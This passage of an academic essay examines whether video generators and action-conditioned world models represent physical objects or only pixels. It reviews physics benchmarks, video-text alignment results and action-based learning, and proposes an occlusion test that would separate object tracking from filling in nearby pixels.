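Video generators produce the pixels of a whole scene, so their mistakes are easier to see. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested whether generators learn physical laws by training them on videos of simple shapes moving and colliding in a two-dimensional simulator. The generators predicted well within the range of their training data but failed outside it, where they imitated the closest training example.

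The project page for *How Far is Video Generation from World Model?* describes a video generator trained only on fast balls, some moving left and some moving right. Given a slow ball moving right, it sometimes reversed the ball's direction, perhaps because a fast ball moving left was the closest match in its training data. Another generator, trained on red balls and blue squares, turned a blue ball into a blue square.

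These generators performed well at many new speeds that lay between their training speeds, so they weren't just replaying memorized videos. When the number of object combinations in training rose from 6 to 60, the share of abnormal videos for new combinations fell from 67% to 10%.

Motamed and colleagues tested commercial and research video generators on Physics-IQ, a set of 396 real videos of physical events, such as a row of dominoes falling with a rubber duck in the way. Each generator received the first 3 seconds of a video, or a single frame, and produced the next 5 seconds. The score compares where, when and how much things moved in the generated and real videos, scaled so that a second recording of the same event would score 100. VideoPoet scored highest, at 29.5. OpenAI's Sora made the most realistic videos but scored 10.0, partly because it added camera cuts.

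*World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (2026) objects that this score measures resemblance to one recording, and a video could obey every physical law without resembling it. Text prompts create a different problem. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that a generator prompted to show an apple falling may be following the words rather than the physics.

Newer generators are better but still make many physical mistakes. In *Physion-Eval* (Du, Zou and colleagues, 2026), experts examined videos from five generators in scenes where physics matters and found at least one physical error in 83.3% of third-person videos and 93.5% of first-person ones. *Principia* (2026) checks whether quantities within each generated video are related as physical laws require. None of the six generators it tested scored above 0.45 on this check, although all scored around 0.8 for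 visual quality.

Some of these models do better on geometry. *Quantitative Video World Model Evaluation for Geometric-Consistency* (2026) measures whether objects keep their shape and change size correctly as they move. CogVideoX-3 came close to real footage on smooth motion and rigid shape, while Sora and others showed large distortions. Keeping an object's shape steady is closer to what distal content requires than getting the effect of a rubber duck right.

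### What failure outside the training range implies

Failure outside the training range doesn't show that a model's states are about pixels. A thermometer that works only between −10 and 50 degrees still measures temperature within that range. Similarly, people who thought that heavy stones always fall faster than light ones were wrong, but their belief was still about stones.

How a model fails is more informative. A generator that makes a slow ball speed up could have a state for the ball and a poor estimate of its speed. That explanation is harder to defend when the generator turns a blue ball into a blue square, because nothing in its prediction seems to stand for one object that lasts from frame to frame. On theories such as Shea's, we should also ask which correspondence explains the model's success. If the generator succeeds by matching the nearest training video, a resemblance between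 its states and the laws of motion may explain very little of that success.

Even perfect extrapolation wouldn't show whether a model had learned a rule about balls or a rule about patches of colour. In Kang and colleagues' simulator, a ball moving at a constant speed appears as a patch that shifts by the same number of pixels in each frame, so the two rules give the same prediction at every speed. Telling them apart requires scenes where their predictions differ, such as ones where the ball goes behind something or moves away from the camera.

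### Agreement between video and text

Agreement with text is another possible test of whether a video model represents objects. *Dynamic Reflections* (Zhu, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared 121 vision and language models using the neighbour score, with ten neighbours among 1,024 short videos. Each video had ten captions, written by different people. The best image model scored about 0.21 with one frame and one caption. With more frames and captions, the best scores approached 0.4.

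Zhu and colleagues fitted a curve to show how the score depends on the number of frames, f, and captions, c:

score = S − (A / f^α + B / c^β).

S is the score that unlimited frames and captions would give, and the other letters measure how much is lost with fewer. For VideoMAEv2, S is 0.41, A is 0.15, B is 0.13, α is 0.75 and β is 1.30. Their curves for this model and for DINOv2, an image model that processes frames separately, give these scores:

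| Frames | Captions | VideoMAEv2 | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| 16 | 1 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| 16 | 10 | 0.38 | 0.36 |

VideoMAEv2 gains more from extra frames than DINOv2 does, but with 16 frames and ten captions its lead is only 0.02. DINOv2 embeds each frame separately and the embeddings are then averaged, so it can't follow anything from one frame to the next. Most of the agreement therefore doesn't require tracking objects.

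The order of events also mattered little. When a caption said that one coloured circle appears after another, its nearest neighbour in the language models' representations was usually the same caption with the colours swapped, which describes the opposite order. With real videos, putting a caption's events in the wrong order lowered agreement only slightly.

Among video models trained without text, VideoMAEv2 had the highest agreement with text, yet it did barely better than an untrained network on Garrido and colleagues' tests of impossible events. A model can evidently have high agreement with text and little sensitivity to how objects behave. Among models trained only on video, higher agreement was associated with better action recognition and depth estimation, but only weakly with better tracking of a single point through a video.

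### Whether a model has to act

All the models so far predict what happens without affecting it. Pezzulo and colleagues, who defend active inference, argued in 2024 that this is a basic limitation. They think genuine understanding depends on acting, because living things have to predict the sensory consequences of their own actions and they test their models of the world by acting.

Action could help with distal content in two ways. It can separate causes that always occur together in passive data. For example, someone who suspects that a dog is only a pattern on a screen can check by walking behind it. Action also supplies a standard of success beyond the input, since a robot that reaches for a cup either gets it or doesn't.

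A passive model can still learn from people's actions. A video of a child knocking over a tower shows what happens when someone pushes it. Astronomers also learned a great deal about stars without being able to move them, though they could choose where to look and what to measure. Motamed and colleagues are optimistic that prediction alone could teach models much more physics, and note that language models learned grammar that way. They and *World Models* (2026) both leave open whether interaction is necessary.

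The reply is stronger as a claim about learning than as a claim about content. A model can learn what causes what from people's actions, but prediction is still the only thing it can succeed or fail at.

*Action-conditioned* models are an intermediate case. They receive an action, such as a robot's movement, and predict what will follow. V-JEPA 2-AC, a version of V-JEPA 2, works this way. But training can still score such a model on its predictions and not on whether the robot succeeds at a task such as getting a cup. The actions also needn't be real. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) explains that Genie learns its own codes for the changes between frames of ordinary video and treats those codes as actions.

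Hristov and colleagues tested three action-conditioned models by giving them the wrong action for an observed outcome. The error rose in all three, so the models use the action. But changing the colours also raised the error, even though the motion was the same.

*Two Actions from One State* (2026) describes Fork-JEPA, which learns by comparing the results of different actions taken from the same starting point. The researchers either made an object jump to a new place, which no action could cause, or changed only a colour. In a simple task with two rooms, the jump raised Fork-JEPA's error 7.5 times as much as the colour change did. For an earlier model, LeWorldModel, the ratio was 1.3. In two other tasks, the ratios were 3.4 and 3.0 for Fork-JEPA, and 2.5 and 1.9 for LeWorldModel. Both models received the same events, so the size of the change in the pixels can't explain the difference in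 their ratios. Comparing actions may have made Fork-JEPA's predictions depend more on where things are and less on how they look.

### Language, vision and action

Milano and Nolfi asked whether learning to act gives representations the same structure as learning from text. They trained an agent in a simulated grid world to follow instructions such as "go to the red ball", and compared its embeddings of 108 instructions with those of language models and of models trained on pictures and text. The agent and the best-matching models shared about 70% of an instruction's 15 nearest neighbours, compared with 13% by chance. Milano and Nolfi conclude that language, vision and action lead to partly shared structures of meaning.

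The agreement may be much coarser than that suggests. The 108 instructions combine six opening phrases, six colours and three kinds of object, so each instruction shares its colour with 17 others. Suppose that two models group the instructions by colour but order each group in unrelated ways. With k neighbours, they would score k/17 on average. (Grouping by opening phrase would give the same scores.)

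| Neighbours compared | Expected if the models share only one such grouping | Agent and the best-matching models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.04 to 0.07 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.24 to 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.46 to 0.47 |
| 15 | 0.88 | 0.66 to 0.70 |

The measured scores follow the same pattern and are mostly lower. The models could therefore score this high while sharing little more than one grouping, although this doesn't prove that they share nothing else.

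The study is also weaker evidence about vision and action than it seems. Every embedding in the comparison encodes a sentence, including those from the models trained on pictures. The agent learned by copying the recorded actions of another program rather than from the results of its own actions. Pezzulo and colleagues could reasonably say that the agent never had the kind of interaction they consider essential.

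### A test that separates objects from pixels

To separate a model of objects from a model of pixels, researchers need to change what is hidden while keeping the visible frames the same. For example, a box could close over either a ball or an empty patch of floor, slide across the room and then open. From the moment it closes until it opens, the two videos would be identical. The researchers would compare the model's predictions of what is inside:

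| What happens | If the model tracks the ball | If the model fills in from nearby pixels |
|---|---|---|
| The box closes over the ball and slides away | Ball in the box, at its new position | Whatever usually fits the surroundings |
| The box closes over an empty patch and slides away | Empty box | The same as in the first row |
| The ball rolls out just before the box closes | Empty box | The same as in the first row |
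| The box closes over the ball and the light turns blue | Ball in the box, tinted blue | Whatever usually fits the blue surroundings |

Xie and Alanwar ran tests much like the first three, and the standard V-JEPA 2 didn't keep track of a ball when a box carried it away. A model trained on boxes might pass by learning a rule about boxes, so the test should also hide objects in ways that training didn't include, such as behind curtains or in fog.

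A model that correctly predicts the motion of a hidden ball could be using one state for the ball or a separate rule for each kind of scene. Researchers could test this by changing the state that seems to encode the ball's position. If that state represents the ball, the change should alter the predictions of where the ball comes out, where its shadow falls and whether it hits something on the way. If the model has a separate pixel rule for each of these effects, the change would probably alter only one of them.
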